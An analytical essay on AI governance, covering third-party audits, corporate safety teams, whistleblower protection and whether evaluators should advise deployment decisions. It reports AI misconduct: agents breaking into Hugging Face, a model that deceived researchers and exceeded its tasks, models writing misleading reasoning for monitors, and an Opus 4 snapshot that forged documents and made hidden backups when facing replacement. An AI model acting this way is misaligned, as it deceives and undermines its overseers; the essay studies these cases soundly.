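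Requiring audits was not enough at Enron, where the law already did so. The Illinois act also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and forbids fees that depend on the result. The rule on fees would not have addressed Andersen's problem, since its reason to stay quiet was to keep a valuable client. The rule on financial interests might have, but the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a separate consulting contract would count. After Enron, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and created a body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Illinois audit provision does neither. It also lets the company choose and pay the auditor, and doesn't stop it from hiring a different one the next year.

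The audit also addresses a narrower question than METR did, namely whether a company complies with one section of the act. That section mainly requires the company to write a safety framework, follow it and publish certain documents, so a company could set itself modest rules and pass. METR's finding about agents inside the four companies would not by itself have been a violation. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the audit need not check it, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

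Like California's law, the audited section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same exception for good faith. A thorough auditor might therefore have to go further and ask whether a company's public reassurances are true. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that there were no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, so the auditor would have little to measure those reassurances against.

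METR refuses fees but has to ask for access, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a right to access but will depend on the company for next year's contract. Legislators could remove that dependence by building on the shared fee that the state may already charge large developers to cover the cost of running the law. They could have the state collect the auditors' pay in the same way and assign the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

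A current bipartisan draft bill described by DLA Piper would have the US federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers, but each developer would still choose and hire its own auditor.

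## Can a safety team inside an AI company make its warnings count?

A company's own safety team can test an unreleased model without negotiating for access, and can usually reach executives the same day. But the team depends on those executives for its pay and computing power, and if they reject its advice, nobody outside has to hear about it.

### Leike's complaint

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024. He explained on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

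This was closer to irrelevance than to politicization. Leike wrote that the team couldn't get what it needed to do its work, and a rule about who approves a release would not have helped much with that. He didn't accuse anyone of changing a finding or of releasing a particular model against his advice. This is one man's account, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do.

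OpenAI did later devote substantial resources to safety, after an accident. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). American commanders in the Pacific listened more closely to intelligence analysts after Pearl Harbor for much the same reason.

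### Who writes, who advises and who decides

Each of the three leading American developers has a written procedure for turning test results into a decision. The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these texts often, and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August 2026.

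| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in similar reports | Staff, in a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company | Staff, and sometimes outside experts | No separate adviser named |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
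| What the board sees | A board committee can review decisions and demand reports | The decision, the report and the feedback, before the company goes ahead | No set role |

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on every model that could plausibly have reached a dangerous level of ability. The advisory group reads the results and decides whether the model has reached that level, or asks for deeper study. If the model has reached it, a second report describes how it could cause severe harm, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. Its recommendations go to the leadership "for final decision-making", and the board may reverse the leadership's decision.

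So the advisory group makes the judgment and the executives make the decision, much as Kent would have wanted. But the group must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk", which makes that division less clear. This is reasonable advice for anyone who wants to be heard, but an adviser who has already allowed for the disruption has done part of the executives' weighing for them. The executives may never learn what a more cautious recommendation would have been.

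OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, so they could notice if executives overruled the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also requires the company to record why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable events would undermine that justification.

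The board committee dates from the month Leike resigned. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) says the committee oversees major model releases.

Anthropic's procedure involves fewer people. Its Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, which gives the safety side more formal power than OpenAI's advisers have. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so he had reasons to want the next model as well as a duty to hold it back if necessary. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, learn of a decision to go ahead before the company acts on it, but the policy doesn't require their consent.

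Google DeepMind's councils approve the plan rather than just comment on it, which seems to give them more power. How much depends on who sits on the councils and whether Google's product executives can bypass them. The framework doesn't specify either.

Reorganisations can matter more than any of these texts. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Kent would have disliked this, because the same boss would manage the people who build models and the people who judge them. But that boss would presumably have the authority to stop a training run. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month. The team assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and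 says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### One Astra released, the next one shelved

OpenAI made two decisions in late summer 2026 that show the procedure in use. In the first, on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

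By 1 September OpenAI no longer doubted that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Working with experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it as the first model to reach that level. The framework requires adequate safeguards for Critical models while they are still being developed, but only before release for models one level lower. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back a large training run until 28 August.

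OpenAI then judged its safeguards good enough and released Astra in September. Some of its evidence came from a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, meaning the one most likely to do what people intend. It also introduced an alignment test that can block even internal use of such models (OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra).

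The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October, and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed the decision that day (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). In internal tests it had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

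The 2025 framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Deception is not one of them, but it affects the safeguards against them. If a model can break into well-protected systems, its tendency to stay within its instructions is one of the main things keeping it from doing so unprompted. That safeguard is weaker in a model that lies to its testers, even if the model is no better at hacking than its predecessor. If GPT-6.1 went through the framework, the advisory group would probably have assessed its deception this way.

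I̶t is the clearest case so far of a safety judgment stopping a product.

OpenAI had a launch month and a known product, and a named official explained why the model would not be released. The tests are also not a formality, since they produced an unwelcome result only weeks after the company had passed the previous model.

The decision probably didn't cost OpenAI much, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The executives had also seen their own agents attack another company in July, and may have needed no persuading. Jain's remarks report the judgment but don't show whether anyone senior had argued for release.

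Outsiders can't tell from a new version number whether OpenAI repaired the shelved model or trained a different one. To find out what improved, they would need results from the same tests on both versions. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but a shelved model is never deployed. The public may therefore see less evidence of a warning when executives heed it than when they override it.

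### Anthropic's six weeks

In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By the end of November it had changed course, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its model weights than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

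Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

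The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the measures into its model of AI progress to estimate how much they would slow it down (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive, so its figures are not an independent check.

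| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; of nearly all white-collar work, about 4 weeks | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimate) | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months | Superintelligence 126 days later |

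The surprising figure in the first row is explained by the fact that only pretraining stopped, while Anthropic's other research and its competitors' research continued. A repeated wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. The total effect is still less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and all these figures depend on a model of events that haven't happened yet.

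*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is measuring how much it benefits everyone else. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

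For a safety team, though, how long dangerous abilities are delayed is only one measure of success. Anthropic's stated purpose was to gain time for security and alignment. If 100 people spend the six weeks on that work, that is about 600 person-weeks, which could be very valuable even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. Whether the time was worth it will depend on what they fix, which outsiders can't see yet.

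It is also unclear who gave this warning, or whether anyone did. Amodei writes that "we" decided to raise the standard. His safety staff may have pressed him for months, or he may have reached the view by himself. If he reached it by himself, the delay is no evidence that they can change his mind.

### What staff told Axios

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training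 new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

Two dozen sources can't show what thousands of employees think, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company denied the problem in its reply to Mills. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and the company had written six days earlier in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were already slowing them. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

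Staff and executives are therefore closer on public release than the headline suggests, since OpenAI had shelved a model and Anthropic was about to announce its pause. Their harder disagreement is over what the companies do with models they keep. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also go on using an unreleased model to build the next one.

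Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. Some of his employees apparently believe something close to that already, but under the 2025 policy, Amodei and one other person would make that judgment.

Competition limits what even a receptive executive will do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Sutskever, Leike's former colleague, was among them. The statement describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If that's right, a safety team may convince its own executives and still not get its warning acted on, because it would also have to convince people at rival companies.

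Criticism has at least become easier to voice from inside. Leike made his complaint as he left. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead posted in September 2026, while still in the job, that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But the post quoted an essay by the chief executive, so it is a poor test of how Anthropic treats people who disagree with him.

### When a company announces only the warnings it heeded

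Suppose the safety team at one company gives four serious warnings in a year, and the team at another gives thirty. Executives at each company act on three, announcing a delay each time. The first company has acted on 75 per cent of its warnings and the second on 10 per cent, but their public records look the same.

An AI company has a strong incentive to publicise the warnings it heeded, while those it ignored become public only through a leak, a lawsuit or an accident. In intelligence, the public record is skewed towards warnings that leaders ignored. Anyone comparing the two fields could easily conclude that AI executives listen better than presidents do, when the difference may come entirely from who makes the warnings public.

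Outsiders can learn more from an announced delay if it plainly hurt the company. It is hard to show that Anthropic's did. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped on the news of the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay announcing the delay. A delay that pleases investors can still be sincere, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if caution lost it money. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

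If OpenAI documents its advisory group's decisions as promised, somebody could probably count how often the leadership departed from the group's advice, and publish the count without naming a model or revealing a secret. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI could ask for the same summaries that employees can.

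### What whistleblower protection adds

Without such a count, the public depends on employees to report the warnings that had no effect, and in 2024 doing so was risky. The week Leike left, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. Its framework now lets any employee raise concerns about violations through an internal policy.

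California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, goes further. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If it retaliates, they can sue, and once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same without the report. The intelligence agencies' objectivity rules gave Michael Collins no such remedy when Gabbard dismissed him after the Venezuela memo.

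Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter more than the right to sue, because it gives a researcher whose warning the executives have rejected a second route to the board. Otherwise, the board would hear about the dispute from those executives.

The law protects employees who reveal hidden facts better than those who disagree with a decision. An employee who knows that the company falsified a test result has a strong case, but one who thinks the executives are accepting too much risk, on evidence everyone has seen, has a weaker one. Disputes between safety teams and their employers are more often of the second kind. Leike's complaint about computing power would probably not have qualified for protection. The law also does not cover disclosures to journalists, so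 it would not help the people who spoke to Axios if their employers identified them.

From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of employees' reports under the law. A low number of reports will be hard to interpret, because employees who trust their executives and employees who fear them may both report nothing.

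## Should evaluators recommend decisions or only report findings?

Safety teams inside AI companies are expected to give advice. OpenAI's advisory group, for example, can recommend that executives hold a model back. Outside evaluators seldom make such recommendations. One exception came in the spring of 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo was later unsure that this had been good advice.

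### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had hired Apollo to catch what its own testers might have missed. It gave Apollo a copy of the model from before the end of training to check for sabotage and "scheming", which means secretly working towards a goal that the model's developers or users don't share.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes tests in which the model works for an invented company. The testers give it a goal and some tools, and let it discover an obstacle, such as a plan to replace it with a model that has a different goal. In some runs they strongly nudge the model by telling it that nothing else matters. In others they only state the goal. One task, which checks whether a model underperforms on purpose, also has a version with no goal.

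The most extreme transcript concerned a farming company. The snapshot forged a legally binding commitment to the animal-welfare policy it favoured, with the supposed approval of a regulator. It also made hidden backups, drafted a press release and wrote a program to restore the policy if anyone removed it. The plan would probably have failed even inside the simulation, because the snapshot had set up part of it incorrectly.

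Anthropic printed Apollo's summary in the system card, the safety report it published with the model. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, though it had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo judged that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. It also made a recommendation: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally."

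The recommendation doesn't follow from the judgment alone. If the snapshot couldn't cause a catastrophe, the reason to hold it back must be some smaller harm, and Apollo did not say how much deception of ordinary users it thought a company could accept.

Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed most of this on the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used an ordinary request for a helpful and honest assistant. Even so, Anthropic called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning".

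Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Apollo's later tests on the released model showed that this was partly right. Without the nudge, the rate of scheming had roughly halved, though it was still higher than for any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the nudge, the rate had not changed significantly.

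So it is hard to say whether Anthropic took the advice. It released a later version, which is what Apollo says it had wanted. But the advice also covered internal use, and Anthropic's reply dealt only with the finished model.

Apollo Research remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. At the time, it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, which safety level applied or what safeguards were coming, and it found it hard to extrapolate from toy scenarios to real use. It now calls the advice a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot before further investigation and training. The original wording was firmer and did not include that condition, so readers had little reason to infer it.

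Apollo seems to have become warier of giving advice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists ten more assessments for AI companies between August 2025 and July 2026. The summaries contain findings and some judgments about risk, but no advice for or against deployment. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and an evaluator who doubts that a test measured anything may do best to report nothing.

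### Reasons to stop before a recommendation

The U.S. Intelligence Community "does not make policy recommendations", according to its website, but its analysts are still expected to make judgments. ODNI, the intelligence director's office, requires them to address the implications of what they report, including anything that affects "opportunities for action", and tells them not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An AI evaluator who publishes scores but refuses to interpret them is doing less than an intelligence analyst is required to do.

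The usual defence of the rule is democratic. Fulton Armstrong, a career CIA analyst who had also worked on the National Security Council staff, argues in *Ways To Make Analysis Relevant But Not Prescriptive* (2002) that Americans elected the policymaker, or the policymaker's boss, to make value judgments. He had noticed that people called many different things "the national interest". Pirated medical textbooks, for example, cost American publishers money but help poor countries train doctors, which is arguably good for the United States too. An expert on piracy can describe both effects but has no special standing to decide which matters more.

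The argument from democratic authority is weaker when the decision-maker is an AI company. Its executives are unelected, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt had no say in choosing them. Evaluators such as Apollo are unelected too. If democratic authority is what matters, evaluators have more reason to take their results to a government than to keep their opinions from the company.

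The argument that evaluators know too little to recommend decisions applies better to AI evaluators than to intelligence analysts. Apollo lacked facts that Anthropic had, and its tests measured only the model's risks. Somebody who spends three weeks trying to make a model deceive people doesn't learn how many programmers or hospitals would benefit from it.

Advice can also make people distrust the evidence. If an evaluator has publicly told a company to stop, readers may treat the evaluator's next measurement as part of a campaign. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by making no specific policy recommendations. World leaders at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 asked for a shared evidence base, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the United States' rival China, nominated members of the report's advisory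 panel. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed drafts. Telling governments what to do would have given all these people much more to disagree about.

The report describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a similar mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

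Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote that it did not aim to designate any system safe, that it was not a regulator, and that it was not responsible for companies' decisions to release. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave a further reason, that the science was "too nascent" to support certificates. Better tests will reduce the lack of evidence but not the lack of authority. The institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

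However, an evaluator who refuses to certify that a model is safe can still advise delay. One successful attack proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it can't. The evaluator could therefore have enough evidence to advise against a release but never enough to endorse one.

### What advice adds

Recommendations attract attention. Two days after Anthropic released Opus 4, Fortune (2025) reported that an outside group had "explicitly advised against deploying" an early version. A business magazine would have been much less likely to report a rise in a model's scheming rate in the setting without a nudge. The advice probably also made it harder for Anthropic to publish Apollo's results without responding, and outsiders learned from the response that nobody had repeated the tests on the final model.

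If evaluators don't recommend a decision, readers may draw their own conclusions about what to do, and the company has the largest stake in the answer. On 9 July 2026 Apollo published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, having found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. That month, some of the agents on the message board connected with the Hugging Face break-in were running on Sol. Apollo's statement may still have been true, since the older models might have behaved just as badly. But Apollo hadn't said whether the older models' risk was acceptable, and a company eager to launch can easily treat a finding of no substantially higher risk as permission.

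Armstrong also disliked bare warnings, although he opposed giving advice. He called merely warning "somewhat extortionary". It protects analysts, who can always say they told you so, and leaves the policymaker exposed with no suggestion of what to do about the problem.

People who favour advice often add that the evaluator understands the results best, but the Opus 4 case only partly supports this. Apollo could compare models from several companies, which few people inside any one of them can do, but Anthropic knew about the fault behind much of the behaviour. Understanding what a result means also helps qualify someone to make a judgment, but it doesn't tell them how much risk to accept.

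Ministers probably need more help interpreting findings than companies do. A company's technical staff can tell whether a 20 per cent rate of deception in a toy scenario is alarming, but most ministers can't. The evaluator may also be the only person in the conversation with no product to sell.

### Values inside the findings

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that reaching a finding requires a value judgment. Advocates of reporting only findings assume that it doesn't. He reasoned that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, anyone would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles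 isn't defective.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide whether it is high enough. Intelligence agencies do roughly this when they use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood. Rudner had already anticipated this reply. To report that the probability is 1.5 per cent, a scientist has to accept that figure, and so decide that the evidence for it is good enough.

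Heather Douglas gave this argument substance in 2000, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, by looking at earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, had come to different counts of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a regulator sees only the total, not how the pathologist judged each slide. Calling a harmless growth a tumour would exaggerate the danger, and industry might pay for needless controls. The opposite mistake would put the public at risk.

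AI evaluators face borderline cases all the time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model clearly schemes in 10 of 100 transcripts and does something odd in another 15, such as leaving a note that could reflect scheming or confusion. The scheming rate is 10 per cent if the evaluator counts only the clear cases and 25 per cent if the odd ones are included.

Deciding how thoroughly to test a model involves the same trade-off. The AI Security Institute has described testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, and if they produce a concerning result, staff spend one or two weeks on more manual work. Full testing by experts can take several more weeks. If staff follow up on weaker signs of danger, they will spend more time on harmless models but miss fewer dangerous ones. The institute says it is still an open question how often the quick tests give false reassurance.

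Douglas later distinguished an acceptable role for values from an unacceptable one. Values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may not take the place of evidence. An evaluator can reasonably count doubtful transcripts as deceptive because missing deception would be harmful, but it can't count an innocent transcript as deceptive because it wants the launch delayed.

An evaluator can often deal with a borderline count by publishing both totals and letting the reader choose. This works for 100 transcripts, but less well for the dozens of small choices in any large test. Rudner and Douglas therefore give good reason to doubt that anyone reports purely neutral findings, but they don't show that evaluators should also recommend decisions. Judging what counts as a tumour is a much smaller decision than deciding whether to ban dioxin, which also depends on what people would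 lose by doing without it.

### One estimate and two decisions

A small illustration, again with invented figures, shows what a recommendation adds. Let the benefit of releasing a model be 1, let a disaster cost *R* times as much, and let *p* be the probability that release causes one. Assume that delay gives up the whole benefit and removes the whole risk. Delay is then the better choice when

*p* × *R* > 1, or *p* > 1/*R*.

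If the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit, delay is better when the probability of harm is above 2 per cent, and if it would be 100 times as large, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. An evaluator who estimates a probability of 1.5 per cent therefore can't recommend for or against delay without choosing a ratio of harm to benefit, which can't be determined by testing the model.

The ratio also depends on whose gains and losses count. A company that considers its revenue and likely legal bills might set it at 50, while a minister who includes harm to bystanders might set it at 100. The two could therefore favor different decisions even if they agreed about every test result.

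A real delay usually gives up only some of the benefit and removes only some of the risk. If a shorter delay gives up a tenth of the benefit and removes half the risk, it is worthwhile when 0.5 × *p* × *R* > 0.1, or *p* > 0.2/*R*.

| Harm relative to benefit (*R*) | Full delay is better above | Choice at 1.5% | Short delay is better above | Choice at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Release | 2% | Release |
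| 50 | 2% | Release | 0.4% | Delay |
| 100 | 1% | Delay | 0.2% | Delay |

The company and the minister now agree. Anyone who thinks the harm would be more than about 13 times the benefit should accept the short delay, so an evaluator could recommend it without taking sides. The evaluator would need to know what the delay would achieve and what would be lost by waiting, which is the kind of context Apollo lacked.

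The usual probability terms in intelligence analysis would be too coarse for this decision. On ODNI's scale, "remote" and "almost no chance" both mean 1 to 5 per cent, so either term would cover a risk of 1.5 per cent and one of 4 per cent, although at a ratio of 50 only the 4 per cent risk justifies a full delay. A figure such as 1.5 per cent would be more useful, but at present evaluators mostly can't defend one, because they don't know how a rate of deception in an invented company translates into a probability of harm outside it.

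### Offering options

Jack Davis wanted analysts to help with decisions without making them. In opportunity analysis, also called action analysis, they identify an adversary's weaknesses, the factors the United States could influence and the probable results of a given action. Davis pointed out that in wartime a commander may ask analysts how best to put pressure on the enemy's leaders, and they answer. He saw no reason they shouldn't also assess the benefits and drawbacks of tactical alternatives in quieter times. He thought officials would listen more readily to analysts about the limits on what they can do if analysts also pointed out opportunities.

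Davis did attach a condition. Analysts should first make sure that officials have heard the bad news, and only then turn to opportunities.

The AI equivalent is to tell a developer which safeguard failed and what might repair it, as the British institute does. This is useful and companies tend to welcome it, but like Kendall's model, it takes the client's goal for granted. An evaluator who keeps finding ways to make a launch safer may never ask whether the launch should happen, and may end up testing their own proposed fix.

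Armstrong was more cautious. He wanted analysts to present several interpretations of the evidence, know the policy debate without joining it, and avoid labels that imply a judgment. He wrote that admiration for Argentina's president Carlos Menem in the 1990s had kept senior officials from seeing the damage corruption was doing. "Scheming" is also a loaded word, and a reader learns more from a report that a model forged a document and hid copies of a file.

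He also noticed that a paper's section on implications may sound like an endorsement of somebody's policy merely because its optimism matches that policy. His model was the radiologist, who takes the picture and reads the spots but leaves "the diagnosis and cure to the doctors". It's an odd choice, since radiologists often suggest a diagnosis and recommend another scan. They have guidelines to help them do this, which set out, for example, which sizes of lung nodule need following up.

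The political scientist Roger Pielke gave the options approach its best-known name in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An honest broker sets out the range of choices and what each would involve, while an issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices to one. He also described a pure scientist, who has no particular decision in mind, and an arbiter, who answers factual questions. He was most critical of experts who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

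Pielke thought facts could settle some decisions. People who see a tornado coming all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where it is heading. People who disagree about abortion won't be reconciled by more medical research. Some AI findings are like the tornado. If an evaluator discovers that anyone can download a company's secret model weights, nobody needs an analysis of the options. Deciding whether to release a model that would help millions of people but might help a few terrorists is closer to the abortion debate.

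For that kind of decision, an honest broker could compare immediate release, release to selected customers, more training and no release. But whoever draws up the list influences the result, and a long list can make a warning easy to miss. Pielke thought committees with varied members were better suited to the work than lone experts. That favours bodies like the one that produced the international report over a small evaluator with a few days' access, which may not know which options the company is considering.

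### Conditional advice and thresholds set in advance

Apollo Research later reconsidered and published the statement it wished it had made. It kept the finding and the judgment about catastrophe, but instead of advising flatly against deployment, it recommended investigating the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before deploying the model.

In the new wording, Apollo still makes a recommendation, but it tells the company what to do and implies when the objection would lapse. Readers of the first version could not tell whether Apollo also objected to the model Anthropic released. However, Apollo now also claims, more boldly than before, that everyday users are likely to experience forms of deception, even though it explains in the same article how hard it is to extrapolate from these tests to real use.

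An evaluator can also make its recommendation conditional on the reader's values. In the first calculation above, it could report a 1.5 per cent risk and add that delay is the better choice for anyone who thinks the harm would be more than about 67 times the benefit. The executive then has to choose a ratio and might have to defend it later.

The decision-maker can make that choice before the test. If a minister has already ruled that a risk above 1 per cent means delay, an evaluator who finds 1.5 per cent need only report that the model is over the limit. The person with authority makes the value judgment, before anyone knows whose launch it will delay.

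The thresholds in use mostly concern abilities, because those are easier to test than probabilities of disaster. The AI Security Institute has aimed to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold and should trigger action. Companies already use thresholds too, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI, for instance, treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and matched the models' safeguards to those ratings.

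A threshold shifts the pressure on an evaluator to the measurement. Once Westmoreland's command in Vietnam was defending an estimate of no more than 300,000 enemy troops, the argument turned to which fighters to count. Evaluators can expect similar arguments over how to score borderline transcripts when a result falls near a threshold that would stop a launch. Settling the scoring rules along with the threshold would help.

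Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone anticipated. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model deceived researchers, which was not one of the three dangers the company tracked under its 2025 framework. An evaluator who discovers a new danger has no threshold to compare it with, and will have to make a judgment and perhaps give advice.

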